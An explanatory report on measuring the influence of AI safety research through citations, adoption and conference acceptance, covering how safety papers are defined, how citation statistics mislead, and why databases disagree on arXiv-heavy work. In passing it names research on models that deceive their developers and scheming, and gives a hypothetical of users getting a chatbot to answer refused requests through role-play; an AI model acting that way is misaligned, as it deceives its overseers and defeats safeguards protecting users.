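# Measuring the influence of AI safety research on machine learning: citations, adoption and conference acceptance

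## What influence on machine learning means and where citations come from

AI safety research is technical work on finding and preventing unintended behaviour in AI systems. Most of it belongs to machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, where safety researchers are far outnumbered by people trying to make such programs more capable or cheaper to run. Safety researchers generally hope to change what those people do, such as which tests they run on a new model. Funders choosing between safety agendas, and researchers deciding which one to spend years on, want to know which agendas have had this influence. They can't read everything, so they look for something to count, such as citations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has grouped research publications into clusters by the citations between them, and used the clusters to see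 how fast three areas of safety research were growing and which publications had been particularly influential.

### How machine learning research reaches its readers

Journal articles are the publications that count most in most sciences, but in computer science refereed conferences are generally the most prestigious venues, according to *Computer Science Should Stay Young*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has written that machine learning "almost completely switched to a conference publication model", with a deadline roughly every two months. *Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for the preference. Companies use conferences to survey a year's results quickly, people who attend get quick feedback and find collaborators, and fixed deadlines make decision dates predictable. Because of this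 preference, evaluation systems designed around journals long left out much of computer science.

Three general conferences matter most in machine learning: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The field also has journals, including the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The three conferences run a joint track where certain papers from these journals can be presented, which suggests that the audience is mostly at the conferences.

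A typical paper appears first as a preprint, a manuscript posted publicly, usually on the repository arXiv, before or without peer review. In *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that preprint servers screen only for basics such as plagiarism or offensive content and usually post a submission within days. They interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction, nine of whom regarded preprinting as a community norm. Interviewees wanted to be visible among a huge number of papers, and some feared that another group would publish the same idea first. The sample is too small to show how common each motive is. Zhou and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually appear in a peer-reviewed venue.

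The authors then submit the paper to a conference. About three reviewers read it in full and score it, and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the scores. All three major conferences run this process on a website called OpenReview and make parts of it public, according to *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025). According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), the number of papers that researchers submitted to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025, and reached 30,709 a year later. NeurIPS accepted about 24.5% of submissions in 2025. The accepted papers that *Whose Safety?* (2026) lists for the three conferences add up to 3,669 in 2020 and 12,319 in 2025.

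Workshops are smaller meetings that run alongside a conference, usually with lighter review. Anyone counting "NeurIPS papers" has to exclude workshop papers. When Tapolcai and colleagues compiled conference papers by Hungarian researchers, they had to filter by hand, because many authors list workshop or demonstration papers as main-conference ones. The label "poster" doesn't identify a workshop paper, since some top conferences give most of the papers that pass full review a poster instead of a talk.

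Some safety research is also published without peer review. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish findings on their own websites, and many researchers post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 safety papers, found mostly through Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of peer-reviewed literature. They describe the forums as central to certain communities and list leaving them out of the review as a limitation. Literature reviews also tend to give such work less weight. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, places conference and journal papers in its strongest tier of evidence, workshop papers in the second, and blogs and technical notes in the fourth.

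A single piece of work can appear first as a company post, then as a preprint, a workshop paper and finally a conference paper, which makes counting harder.

### From reference list to citation count

A paper ends with a reference list, which gives the earlier works its authors drew on or wanted to acknowledge, with enough detail for a reader to find each one. In 1970 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a convention, quoted in *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026), for naming the link between two papers. When a paper draws on an earlier one in a footnote, the later paper has a "reference" to the earlier one, and the earlier paper has a "citation" from the later one.

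A citation database records which documents cite which others, using the reference lists of the citing documents. *Creation and use of Citations in the ADS*, by Accomazzi, Eichhorn and colleagues, describes how the Astrophysics Data System, a database for astronomers, did this in 2006. A program scanned the full text of paper A, found the reference section, split it into entries and extracted the bibliographic details from each. It used those details to guess the identifier of the cited paper, B, checked whether the database held a record under that identifier, and scored how closely the record matched the entry. If the score was high enough, the database stored the pair "A cites B". Inverting the table of stored pairs gave a list of the papers that cite B, and the length of that list is B's citation count.

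The count therefore rises by one only when the database has a record of A, has A's reference list, reads the entry for B correctly and has a record of B. A failure at any of these points lowers the count even if researchers cite B just as often. Preprints can inflate the count, because a paper listed as both a preprint and a published article could have its references counted twice. The astronomers' system matched the two versions to prevent this. Google Scholar, Scopus and other databases handle all of this differently, and the same paper can have quite different counts in each.

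The number of references has also grown. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) find that the average NeurIPS paper had about 11 references in 1987, about 61 in 2022 and 55 in 2024. Between 1987 and 2024, the number of accepted papers rose from fewer than 100 to roughly 4,500. Multiplying these figures gives about a thousand references in NeurIPS papers in 1987 and about a quarter of a million in 2024, so fifty citations were much harder to get in the earlier literature.

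### Output, visibility, use, influence and importance

People who judge research by a number often run five different things together.

*Output* is what a person or group produces, such as papers, datasets, code or forum posts. Martin (1996), in *The Use of Multiple Indicators in the Assessment of Basic Research*, argues that the number of publications measures scientific production reasonably well but scientific progress much less well, because most papers add very little and a few add a great deal.

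*Visibility* is how many researchers come across the work. A famous laboratory's name on the first page and a talk at a major conference both raise it. *The Wisdom of Citing Scientists* (2013) points out that a paper hardly anyone noticed has few opportunities to be cited, whatever its quality, so a lack of citations is a sign of limited usefulness only if the paper was widely read.

*Use* means that later work depends on the earlier work. In *SciPaths* (2026), a project on how discoveries build on one another, annotators keep a contribution only if later researchers needed it to build, evaluate or extend their own work, so a mention in an introduction would not be enough. The guidelines also exclude popularity and citation frequency as reasons to keep a contribution.

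The *influence* of a piece of research is the difference between what other researchers do and what they would have done without it. Under this counterfactual definition, research can be used without having much influence. For example, a team may run one benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) when an equally good one was available. Research can also influence a group without giving it anything to use, as when a negative result persuades the group to drop a project.

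*Importance* is how much the research helps make AI systems safe, whether or not many people cite it. Older writing about research evaluation uses the word differently. Martin defines a paper's importance as the influence it would have if scientific communication were perfect, and its impact as the influence it actually has.

A paper can be highly visible and have almost no influence. Suppose a well-known company posts a preprint showing that users can get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse by asking it to play a character. The preprint spreads on social media, and within two years 900 papers cite it, nearly all in an opening sentence saying that chatbots are easy to manipulate. But two university groups posted the same finding in the same month. Without the company's preprint, the 900 papers would have cited one of the university papers and reported the same experiments.

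Suppose a doctoral student writes a four-page workshop paper about a fault in the scoring program that most groups use to test whether models refuse dangerous requests. The program marks evasive answers as refusals. A dozen people read the paper, and one of them maintains the program and corrects it. Over the next two years, 200 papers report different results than they would have without the correction. The researchers who wrote them cite the program, as is customary, but have never heard of the student, whose paper has six citations. The paper's influence is large because nobody else had been looking for the fault. Its importance, unlike its influence, depends on whether the refusal test had much to do with safety.

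### Estimating a world that did not happen

Kumar, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *CausalCite*, tried to put a figure on the counterfactual. They ask what would have happened to a paper's follow-up studies had the paper never appeared. For a paper *a* and a later paper *b* that builds on it, they define the pairwise causal impact as

PCI(*a*, *b*) = *y*₁ − *y*₀

*y*₁ is the success of *b*, measured as the base-10 logarithm of its citation count, and *y*₀ is the success *b* would have had without *a*. Summing over all the follow-up papers gives the total causal impact of *a*, and dividing by their number gives the average.

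Nobody can observe *y*₀, so the method estimates it. It selects up to ten papers from the same year as *b* that do not descend from *a* and whose titles and abstracts are closest to *b*'s, then averages their success, giving more weight to closer matches. If *b* has 100 citations, the base-10 logarithm of that count is 2. If the estimate is 1.7, or about 50 citations, the pairwise impact is 0.3, meaning that *b* has about twice as many citations as similar papers that did not build on *a*.

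On an earlier set of about 1,000 papers, the resulting scores predicted experts' judgements of impact better than raw citation counts did. But the formula captures something narrower than influence. Its outcome is how well the later paper did, not what its authors chose to work on. The calculation also removes *a* while leaving the rest of the literature unchanged, when someone else might have filled the gap. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) found numerous simultaneous discoveries among Nobel Prize-winning papers, and its annotated examples include 34 papers whose authors refer to the rival discovery. The absence of an excellent, heavily cited paper might therefore have delayed the field by only a few months.

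### What an indicator can stand for

Influence can't be observed directly, so people rely on indicators they can count. In *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI*, Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026) distinguish the construct (the abstract property of interest), the indicator (an observable signal that people believe relates to it) and the metric (a repeatable calculation that gives the indicator a value). Their example is the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that a software project has on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone can look up this number, but counting stars accurately doesn't show whether they indicate scientific impact, which is a question of validity.

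Martin calls citation counts a "partial indicator" because they partly reflect the impact of the work and partly reflect other things, including how visible the authors are, who employs them and the habits of their field. He warns against assuming that these other influences are small or that they cancel out over many papers. An evaluator has to check whether either is true, and should compare only groups that are reasonably alike.

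Three families of indicator come up again and again in judgements of safety research, and each leaves a different amount to inference.

A citation shows only that a database has matched an entry in one document's reference list to another document. We can only infer whether the citing authors read the work, depended on it, or would have acted differently without it. Rangarajan and Krishnan nonetheless describe the citation count as the field's primary proxy for research impact. Kumar and colleagues mention that it favours surveys, software toolkits and datasets. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) reports that citations reflect impact on science better than other aspects of quality, and may undervalue work whose strength is its rigour, its novelty or its effect on society. Safety research aims in large part to affect society.

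Adoption is the actual use of a method, dataset or benchmark in later work. Measuring it means reading the later papers or their code and recording which of them ran the benchmark or trained a model with the method. This is slow, but it shows use directly, without having to infer it from a citation. It still doesn't show what the adopters would have done otherwise, and it misses anyone who took up an idea without naming its source, like the 200 groups with the corrected scoring program.

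A few people decide whether a conference accepts a paper, often before most of the field has read it. Acceptance can add to a paper's later influence by making the paper more visible, and evaluators also use it to predict that influence, though the prediction is unreliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. Arbuzov and colleagues report that both times the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted.

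## Which papers are counted and how the counts are compared

Counting citations to safety research first requires deciding which papers are safety research. There is no agreed list, and two recent totals differ by a factor of about 250.

*The state of global AI safety research*, released in April 2024 by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of CSET, estimated that about 30,000 safety articles were published from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Safety articles had 33 citations on average, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. That comes to about 990,000 citations to safety research.

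Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, arrived at 3,971. The three authors, from Universiti Teknologi Malaysia and Universiti Tenaga Nasional, searched Scopus for publications up to 20 June 2025 with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. They got 608 papers, the oldest from 1995, with 6.53 citations each on average. (Their text once gives the total as 6,071, but 3,971 is the figure in their table and the one that fits the average.)

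### Why the totals differ so much

ETO has 49 times as many papers and five times as many citations per paper, so its citation total is about 250 times as large.

The different periods covered probably explain much of the difference in citations per paper. The Scopus search covers thirty years, but 318 of its 608 papers came out in 2024 or 2025 and had less than 18 months to collect citations. The periods don't explain the difference in the number of papers, since for 2017 to 2022, the years ETO covered, ETO has nearly 160 times as many papers as the Scopus search, which found 190.

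Most of that difference arises because Azmi and colleagues searched for a phrase, while ETO looked for a subject, and many papers on the subject never use the phrase. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2015), a founding paper on inputs designed to make a model fail, had more than 6,000 citations by early 2022, more than all 608 Scopus papers together. The most cited paper on the Scopus list has 104.

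The choice of search terms can change the count greatly, even within Scopus. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, also searched Scopus, but topic by topic, for explainability, fairness, robustness and so on. They adjusted each search until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant. The five journals with the most technical safety papers held 1,039 of them up to 2019, while the phrase search finds 74 papers in the whole of Scopus for the same years. The database matters too, since Scopus leaves out much of the preprint literature, whereas ETO merges many sources into a corpus that Semafor put at 260 million articles.

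The phrase search also returns papers that have little to do with safety research. The fifteenth paper on the list of most cited papers is a review of ways to estimate the charge of aircraft batteries.

ETO has since replaced its 2024 figures. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, from 2025, counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, still 2% of AI research. They averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. In 2026, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* changed the period covered to 2019–2024. The new data list 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles in all.

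### Where to draw the boundary

ETO defines safety research as work on "ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes work on adversarial inputs, explainability, bias, alignment with human values, and monitoring, but excludes most work on privacy and public policy, and all research agendas. CSET staff labelled a set of articles by this definition. ETO then wrote simple rules, based mostly on keywords, to reproduce the labels, and kept only rules that were right about at least 74% of the articles they selected. ETO used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in the corpus. ETO says the classifier sometimes produces false positives and all the resulting numbers are estimates.

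Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used clusters of papers linked by citations to decide which papers to count. They searched for keywords, leaving out "distributional shift" because the term is common throughout machine learning, and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword. After reading titles and then abstracts, they kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% of a sample looked relevant. These held 15,197 papers. About 4,000 were in clusters on reward learning, which aims to get systems to learn what people want, and the rest were in clusters on robustness and interpretability. The method finds papers that draw on the same literature even if they use different terms, but it misses safety papers in clusters about something else.

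The widest disagreement is between two studies of much the same conferences. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched for safety and ethics keywords and had a language model check the matching papers. They count robustness, uncertainty and explainability as safety. *Whose Safety?* also used a language model to sort papers, but limited safety to the risks of highly capable systems, such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. It classed 2,182 of 69,290 papers as safety. The two studies share 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety research. *Whose Safety?* classed only 27% of these as safety, 31% as reliability, 10% as ethics and 32% as general machine learning. The last group includes some papers that use the word "safe" in another sense. The two studies agreed on about four-fifths of the ethics papers,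 so careless labelling is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement over safety.

Both definitions are valid, but they suit different questions. The clusters that ETO singled out in 2024 were about data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and unfamiliar inputs, so its figure of 33 citations per article mostly reflects how often people cite that kind of work. The figure is of little use to a funder of research on models that deceive their developers. Even under the narrow definition in *Whose Safety?*, only 28 of the 2,182 papers were about scheming and deception, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

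### Why averages mislead

Even if everyone agreed on which papers to count, they would still have to choose how to summarise the counts. The choice matters because citations are heavily skewed, with most papers getting few and a handful getting a great many. *Whose fairness?* (2026) analysed 692 papers on bias in AI, which have a mean of 93.5 citations (the total divided by the number of papers) and a median of 9 (the count of the middle paper when all of them are ordered by citations).

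Citations to safety research are also concentrated in a small share of the papers. On ETO's *AI safety* page, the American articles from 2019 to 2024 average 48.1 citations. The 1,643 articles in ETO's top-cited group average 235.3, so the other 10,186 must average about 18. The top-cited group therefore makes up 14% of the articles and has about 68% of the citations.

Citations are spread unevenly across papers, partly because citations attract more citations, a process network scientists call preferential attachment. A single paper can sometimes distort an average. *Citation success index* (Milojević, Radicchi and Bar-Ilan, 2016) compared 15,906 journals by impact factor, the mean number of citations in one year to a journal's papers from the previous two. A crystallography journal, *Acta Crystallographica Section A*, had one of the two highest, above *Nature*. One of its articles, about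 a widely used program, had received 6,890 citations that year, while its next most cited article had 21. The journal's impact factor later fell back to about 2.

### Other ways to summarise citations

The *h-index* is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the papers have at least *h* citations each. A single very highly cited paper barely changes it. It grows with the size of the collection, so the h-index of 32 for the Scopus papers can't be compared with one for ETO's 30,000 papers. It also helps catch mistakes. Azmi and colleagues write that only 12 of their papers have 20 citations or more, which an h-index of 32 rules out. The numbers in their table are citations per year, not totals.

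The *top-10% share* compares a group with everything published around it:

top-10% share = (papers of the group among the most cited 10% of their field and year) ÷ (all papers of the group)

A group of papers that is cited as well as its field scores 10%. ETO's *Documentation* describes a similar "top-cited" view, but ETO's safety figures rank safety articles only against each other. This ranking is useful for comparing countries. In the 2025 update, American authors contributed to 30% of all safety articles and 44% of the top-cited ones. The ranking can't show whether safety research is cited more than the rest of AI, because a tenth of safety articles always count as top-cited.

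*Normalisation* divides each paper's citations by what is usual for papers like it:

normalised score = *c* ÷ *e*

Here *c* is the paper's citation count and *e* is the mean count of all papers from the same field and year. A score of 2 means the paper has twice the mean number of citations. A group's score is normally the mean over its papers, so a single very highly cited paper can still dominate it.

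The difficult part of comparing citation counts is choosing the field to compare against. *Comparing the impact of subfields in scientific journals* (Chacón, Silva and Amancio, 2020) examined 450,000 physics papers and found that two subfields in the same journal could differ more in impact than two journals did. Comparing safety papers with all of AI gives a score that partly reflects how fashionable safety topics are, while comparing them only with each other gives an average score of 1 by definition.

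Age is easier to deal with. Recent AI papers simply haven't had time to collect citations, as *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) points out about work from after 2020. One correction is *citation density*:

citation density = citations ÷ days since the paper appeared

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses citation density to compare safety papers of different ages, leaving out self-citations. Azmi and colleagues use the term for citations per year. On their list, a 2024 survey of out-of-distribution detection ranks third by total citations, with 95, and first by citations per year. Density treats citations as if they arrived at a steady rate, which they generally don't, so comparing papers from the same year is safer when there are enough of them.

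The *Citation Success Index* does away with averages. Milojević and colleagues define it as the probability that a random paper from a target group *t* has more citations than a random paper from a reference group *r*:

*S* = Σ [*P*ₜ(>*c*) + ½*P*ₜ(*c*)] × *P*ᵣ(*c*), summed over *c* = 0, 1, 2, …

*P*ₜ(>*c*) is the fraction of target papers with more than *c* citations, *P*ₜ(*c*) is the fraction with exactly *c*, and *P*ᵣ(*c*) is the fraction of reference papers with exactly *c*. The index is the percentage of all possible pairs of a target paper and a reference paper in which the target paper has more citations, with each tie counted as half. An index of 50% means the groups do equally well. For *Acta Crystallographica Section A* against *Nature*, the index was 5%.

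### Ten invented papers

Suppose five safety papers have 0, 3, 6, 9 and 982 citations, and five other papers from the same field and year have 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. Pairing each safety paper with each of the other papers gives 25 pairs. The safety paper has more citations in 6 of them, or 24%. Five of those 6 pairs include the safety paper with 982 citations, and the sixth compares the safety paper with 9 to the other paper with 8.

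| Measure | Safety papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 200 | 12 |
| Mean normalised score (all ten papers as the field) | 1.89 | 0.11 |
| Top-10% share (the top one of the ten) | 20% | 0% |
| Median | 6 | 12 |
| h-index | 3 | 5 |
| Citation Success Index against the other group | 24% | 76% |

The safety papers are far ahead on the first three measures and behind on the last three. If the count of 982 were 17 instead, the safety papers' mean would drop from 200 to 7, but the index would stay at 24%.

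This stability is a drawback if the paper with 982 citations changed the field, because the index gives it no more credit than a paper with 17. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, ask whether a subfield should be judged by its average paper or by the ones that stand out, and leave the question open. The mean may well be more relevant to someone funding a few risky projects in the hope of one great success. The median or the index is better for predicting how the next ordinary paper will do.

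Comparisons of real safety papers also give mixed results, though less dramatic ones. Chu and colleagues compared 31 papers that introduce safety benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same topics. The other papers usually had higher averages, but the reported rank statistic for citation counts converts to a Citation Success Index of about 56% in favour of the benchmark papers. With so few benchmark papers, the plausible range is 47% to 66%, so there may well be no difference between the two groups.

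### What 33 against 16 can show

Some of ETO's comparison still holds. If safety research made up 2% of AI articles and averaged about twice as many citations per article as AI research overall, it received about 4% of the citations to AI research. Skew in citation counts doesn't affect this share, because it depends only on totals.

ETO's comparison of means doesn't show that a typical safety paper is cited more than a typical AI paper. The invented safety papers had a mean nearly 17 times as high, yet had fewer citations in three-quarters of the pairings. Raising the mean of 30,000 articles from 16 to 33 takes 510,000 extra citations. One outlier couldn't produce that gap, but about fifty papers with 10,000 citations each could.

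Milojević and colleagues offer a way to guess the index from the means alone. For most journals it is close to

*S* = 1 ÷ (1 + *x*^−1.23)

where *x* is the ratio of the two impact factors, as long as the target journal has the higher one. For 33 against 16 this gives 71%, and for the newer 28 against 16 it gives 67%. The formula works because journals with the same mean usually have similarly shaped distributions. When the shape is unusual it fails badly: for the invented papers it gives 97%, and the true index is 24%. ETO's safety articles come from a great many venues and subjects, so 71% is a reasonable first guess and no more than that.

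The reference group also matters. ETO's figure of 16 is an average over everything it counts as AI research, and about a tenth of that in the 2019–2024 data is AI applied to medicine. Safety papers could exceed this average and still be ordinary among machine learning papers. Comparing the Scopus study's 6.53 with ETO's 16 would suggest that safety papers do worse than average, but that conclusion would be no sounder, because most of the Scopus papers were very new.

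A better test would define safety beforehand, compare safety papers with other papers from the same conference and year, and report the index together with the means. Mosbach and colleagues did much of this for interpretability papers at two language-processing conferences.

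## Why citation databases disagree about arXiv-heavy safety research

Comparing safety papers with others from the same conference and year still requires a citation count for every paper, and databases can give very different counts for the same paper. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, it had 206,819 citations in Google Scholar but only 6,466, about 3% as many, in OpenAlex, a free database that many studies of research now rely on.

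Few papers are affected that badly, but the same causes apply to most of machine learning, where a paper usually goes up on arXiv first and appears at a conference later or never. Safety research is probably more affected than most, because some of it is only ever published on arXiv.

A database misses a citation when it lacks the citing document, lacks that document's reference list or fails to match the reference to the cited work. For work that starts on arXiv, the database may also hold the preprint and the conference version as two records, with the citations divided between them.

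### What each database collects

Web of Science and Scopus are selective databases, whose staff choose journals and conferences and index what appears in them. Google Scholar is inclusive and crawls the web for academic documents wherever they appeared, though Google publishes little about how. *Coverage of highly-cited documents in Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and Delgado López-Cózar, 2018) draws this distinction and argues that it matters because nobody can tell in advance where a highly cited document will appear. Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and OpenAlex, which a non-profit launched in 2022, are also inclusive.

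When publishers register a DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code for a document) with the registration agency Crossref, they also deposit details of the document. Other databases draw heavily on those details.

The table gives the usual treatment of a machine learning paper that its authors post on arXiv and later present at a conference.

| Database | Where its documents come from | The arXiv preprint | The conference paper |
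|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Journals and proceedings that its staff select | Absent from the main collection | Present if the database covers the conference |
| Scopus | Journals and proceedings that its staff select | Mostly absent | Present if the database covers the conference |
| Google Scholar | The web | Present | Usually grouped with the preprint |
| Semantic Scholar | Publishers, repositories and the web | Present | Usually merged with the preprint |
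| OpenAlex | Crossref, DataCite, repositories and other sources | Present, with gaps | Often a separate record |
| Crossref | Deposits by publishers | Absent | Present if the publisher registered a DOI there |

### Citing documents that the database lacks

Martín-Martín and colleagues took 2,515 documents from Google Scholar's lists of the most cited work of 2006 and looked them up in the two selective databases, Web of Science and Scopus. Of the 570 documents in engineering and computer science, Web of Science lacked 66 (11.6%), 40 of which were conference papers, and Scopus lacked 14 (2.5%). Across all fields, the most common reason a document was missing was that the database had started covering its journal or conference after 2006 and hadn't added the earlier years.

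These documents date from before preprints became the norm in machine learning. They were the most cited in their subjects, so coverage of ordinary papers may well be worse. When a database lacks a document, it also misses that document's citations to other papers. This affects papers that exist only on arXiv, which are not in Web of Science's main collection and are seldom in Scopus.

Crossref lacks arXiv papers because arXiv registers its DOIs with a different agency, DataCite, as Van Eck and Waltman explain in *Crossref as a source of open bibliographic metadata for preprints*. For example, arXiv issued the DOI on its page for Vaswani's paper through DataCite. A database that gets most of its documents from Crossref therefore needs another source of arXiv papers.

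OpenAlex has such a supply, but it has had large gaps. In a post on OpenAlex's user forum on 26 November 2025, Miura (2025) calculated that the database lacked about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers, 37% of those in quantitative biology and 74% of those in astrophysics. For most other preprint servers, it had over 98% of the papers with DOIs. The missing arXiv papers were mostly from 2007 to 2021, and Miura suspected a connection to arXiv assigning DOIs only since 2022. This is one user's calculation, not a published study, so the exact percentages may be off. If the pattern is right, it affects safety papers from the 2010s that never went to a conference, both as cited works and as sources of citations to others.

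Semantic Scholar covers arXiv well but is unreliable about which papers conferences accepted. *MasterSet* (Ratul, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected lists of accepted papers from the conferences' own websites and compared them with Semantic Scholar's results for every year of NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and AAAI, another large AI conference. Semantic Scholar's results lacked 21,053 accepted papers and included 19,822 records that didn't belong. For NeurIPS from 2000 to 2024, 2,105 papers were missing, about 9% of those collected. The extra records were whole proceedings volumes, workshop papers, and duplicates of papers that had both a preprint and a final version.

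A paper missing from Semantic Scholar's list for NeurIPS may still be in the database as an arXiv preprint, so its references can still count. The figures are therefore strong evidence against using Semantic Scholar to decide which papers a conference accepted, but weaker evidence that citations are missing from the database.

Ratul and colleagues attribute the very large shortfalls for 2024 and 2025 to indexing delay, the time a database takes to add new papers. This delay most affects the citation counts of recent work, because nearly all the papers that could cite it are also recent.

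### Reference lists that never reach the database

A record without a reference list adds nothing to any paper's citation count. Crossref requires a preprint's title and date, but not its reference list. Van Eck and Waltman examined 763,951 preprint records in Crossref from 2023 and 2024. Almost all of those from bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main servers for biology and medicine, had references. More than half of those from SSRN, one of the two largest servers in the analysis, had none. Several servers deposited no references, including TechRxiv, which belongs to the engineering society IEEE.

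For arXiv papers, a database has to extract the references from the file, usually a PDF. The programs that do this can make errors without any visible sign. Ratul and colleagues used one called Nougat and found that it sometimes renumbered a paper's references in the order they appeared in the text, so that a citation pointed to the wrong entry. It also misread digits. They switched to GROBID for the 6% of papers where they detected such errors. OpenAlex also uses GROBID to parse PDFs.

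Publishers can also withhold references. Haupka (2025), in *Is Semantic Scholar suitable for enriching references in OpenAlex?*, compared the two databases on about 37.5 million journal articles from 2015 to 2023. OpenAlex had about 983 million references to works in its own index and Semantic Scholar had 897 million, but Semantic Scholar had more for about 9 million of the articles. Some Semantic Scholar records carried a notice that the publisher had removed the references, and in other cases references visible on its website were missing from its API. Each database has more references for some articles, which is one reason for an evaluator to try both. The comparison covers only journal articles, so it can't settle which database is better for conference papers or preprints.

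*Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* (2026) finds that OpenAlex lacks references more often for articles from less prestigious institutions, lower-impact journals and poorer countries. Of the Global South articles below the median on both institutional prestige and journal impact, 57% had no references in OpenAlex. OpenAlex would therefore tend to miss more citations to a safety method popular at little-known universities than to one popular at Stanford.

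### References with no match

Web of Science and Scopus keep a paper's whole reference list, including entries they can't link to a record. OpenAlex keeps only the references it has linked to one of its own records, according to *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (Culbert, Hobert and colleagues, 2024). When a match fails, OpenAlex drops the entry, so researchers can't retry the match later with a better program.

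A database can easily match a reference to the cited work if the reference includes a DOI and the database has a DOI for that work. In OpenAlex, 28% of the records from 2015 to 2022 had no DOI, compared with 19% in Web of Science and 9% in Scopus. Machine learning references also often omit the DOI. They may give an arXiv number, or name the same conference as NIPS, NeurIPS or "Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems". The database then has to compare titles, authors and years, and authors sometimes change a title between the preprint and the final paper.

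### One paper, two records

Databases have to identify when an arXiv preprint and a conference paper are the same work, but arXiv's records often don't link the two. Bloch, Rückert and Friedrich (2023), in *PreprintResolver*, found that 78% of arXiv's computer science preprints had no information about a published version. They searched four databases for published versions of a random sample of 1,000 such preprints, all from before 2022. A match generally required an almost identical title and at least 70% of the same authors.

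DBLP, a computer science bibliography, yielded a published version for 51% of the sampled preprints, Semantic Scholar for 49%, Crossref for 47% and OpenAlex for 30%. Together they yielded one for 60%, but only 19% had a match in all four. Some of the 40% without a match were presumably never published elsewhere, and others may have changed their titles too much for the program to match them. The researchers checked 100 of the matches by hand, and each had at least one plausible published version.

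OpenAlex often keeps separate records for a paper's preprint and published versions, each with its own citation count. Miura regards this as an advantage, because it lets researchers study how people cite preprints. But anyone who takes one record's count as the paper's total may undercount its citations. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* gives separate records as a reason for the low OpenAlex count of *Attention Is All You Need*. Missing documents alone could hardly explain it, because the count would still be around 100,000 even if OpenAlex lacked half of the citing papers.

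### How far apart the totals end up

*The Science Data Lake* (Wilinski, 2026) linked several open databases by DOI and compared citation counts for about 121 million papers from all fields. Counts in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex had a correlation of 0.76 and differed by 4.14 citations on average. The relative gap was largest for papers with fewer than ten citations, at about 20%.

The 0.76 correlation gives heavy weight to papers with huge citation counts, so a few bad records can lower it. One paper had 257,887 citations in Semantic Scholar and none in OpenAlex. The correlation is therefore a poor guide to how well the databases agree on a typical paper, but a reasonable warning that they can disagree widely on famous ones.

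The age of the data also contributes to the disagreement. Wilinski included a third source, SciSciNet, a dataset for studying science that builds on OpenAlex's records and whose figures end around 2022. Its counts correlate with OpenAlex's at 0.86 and with Semantic Scholar's at 0.87, so an older version of a database can apparently differ from the current one as much as it differs from a competitor.

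Wilinski had to leave out papers without a DOI, an estimated 5–15% of the total, and the correlations cover only papers found in all three databases. A paper missing from one database doesn't count as a disagreement, so the correlations probably overstate how consistent the databases are for arXiv papers.

### Agreement on 16.8 million publications

The best evidence in OpenAlex's favour comes from Culbert and colleagues. For 16.8 million publications from 2015 to 2022 that Web of Science, Scopus and OpenAlex all held, they counted the references that linked to another record in the same database. OpenAlex had 34.9 per publication, and the other two had 33.4 each. The three were still close when they counted only references to works from 1996 onwards. For ordinary journal literature, OpenAlex, which is free, did about as well as the two expensive databases.

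This result doesn't carry over to arXiv. The researchers matched records by DOI and dropped any without one. They also required each publication to be in both Web of Science and Scopus, which ruled out papers that exist only on arXiv. The shared set was 61% of Scopus's records for those years but only 22% of OpenAlex's. Across all of OpenAlex, the average fell to 7.6 references per record, compared with 16.9 in Web of Science and 18.7 in Scopus. Part of that drop comes from the many kinds of document in OpenAlex that have few or no references, but it still shows how unrepresentative the shared set is.

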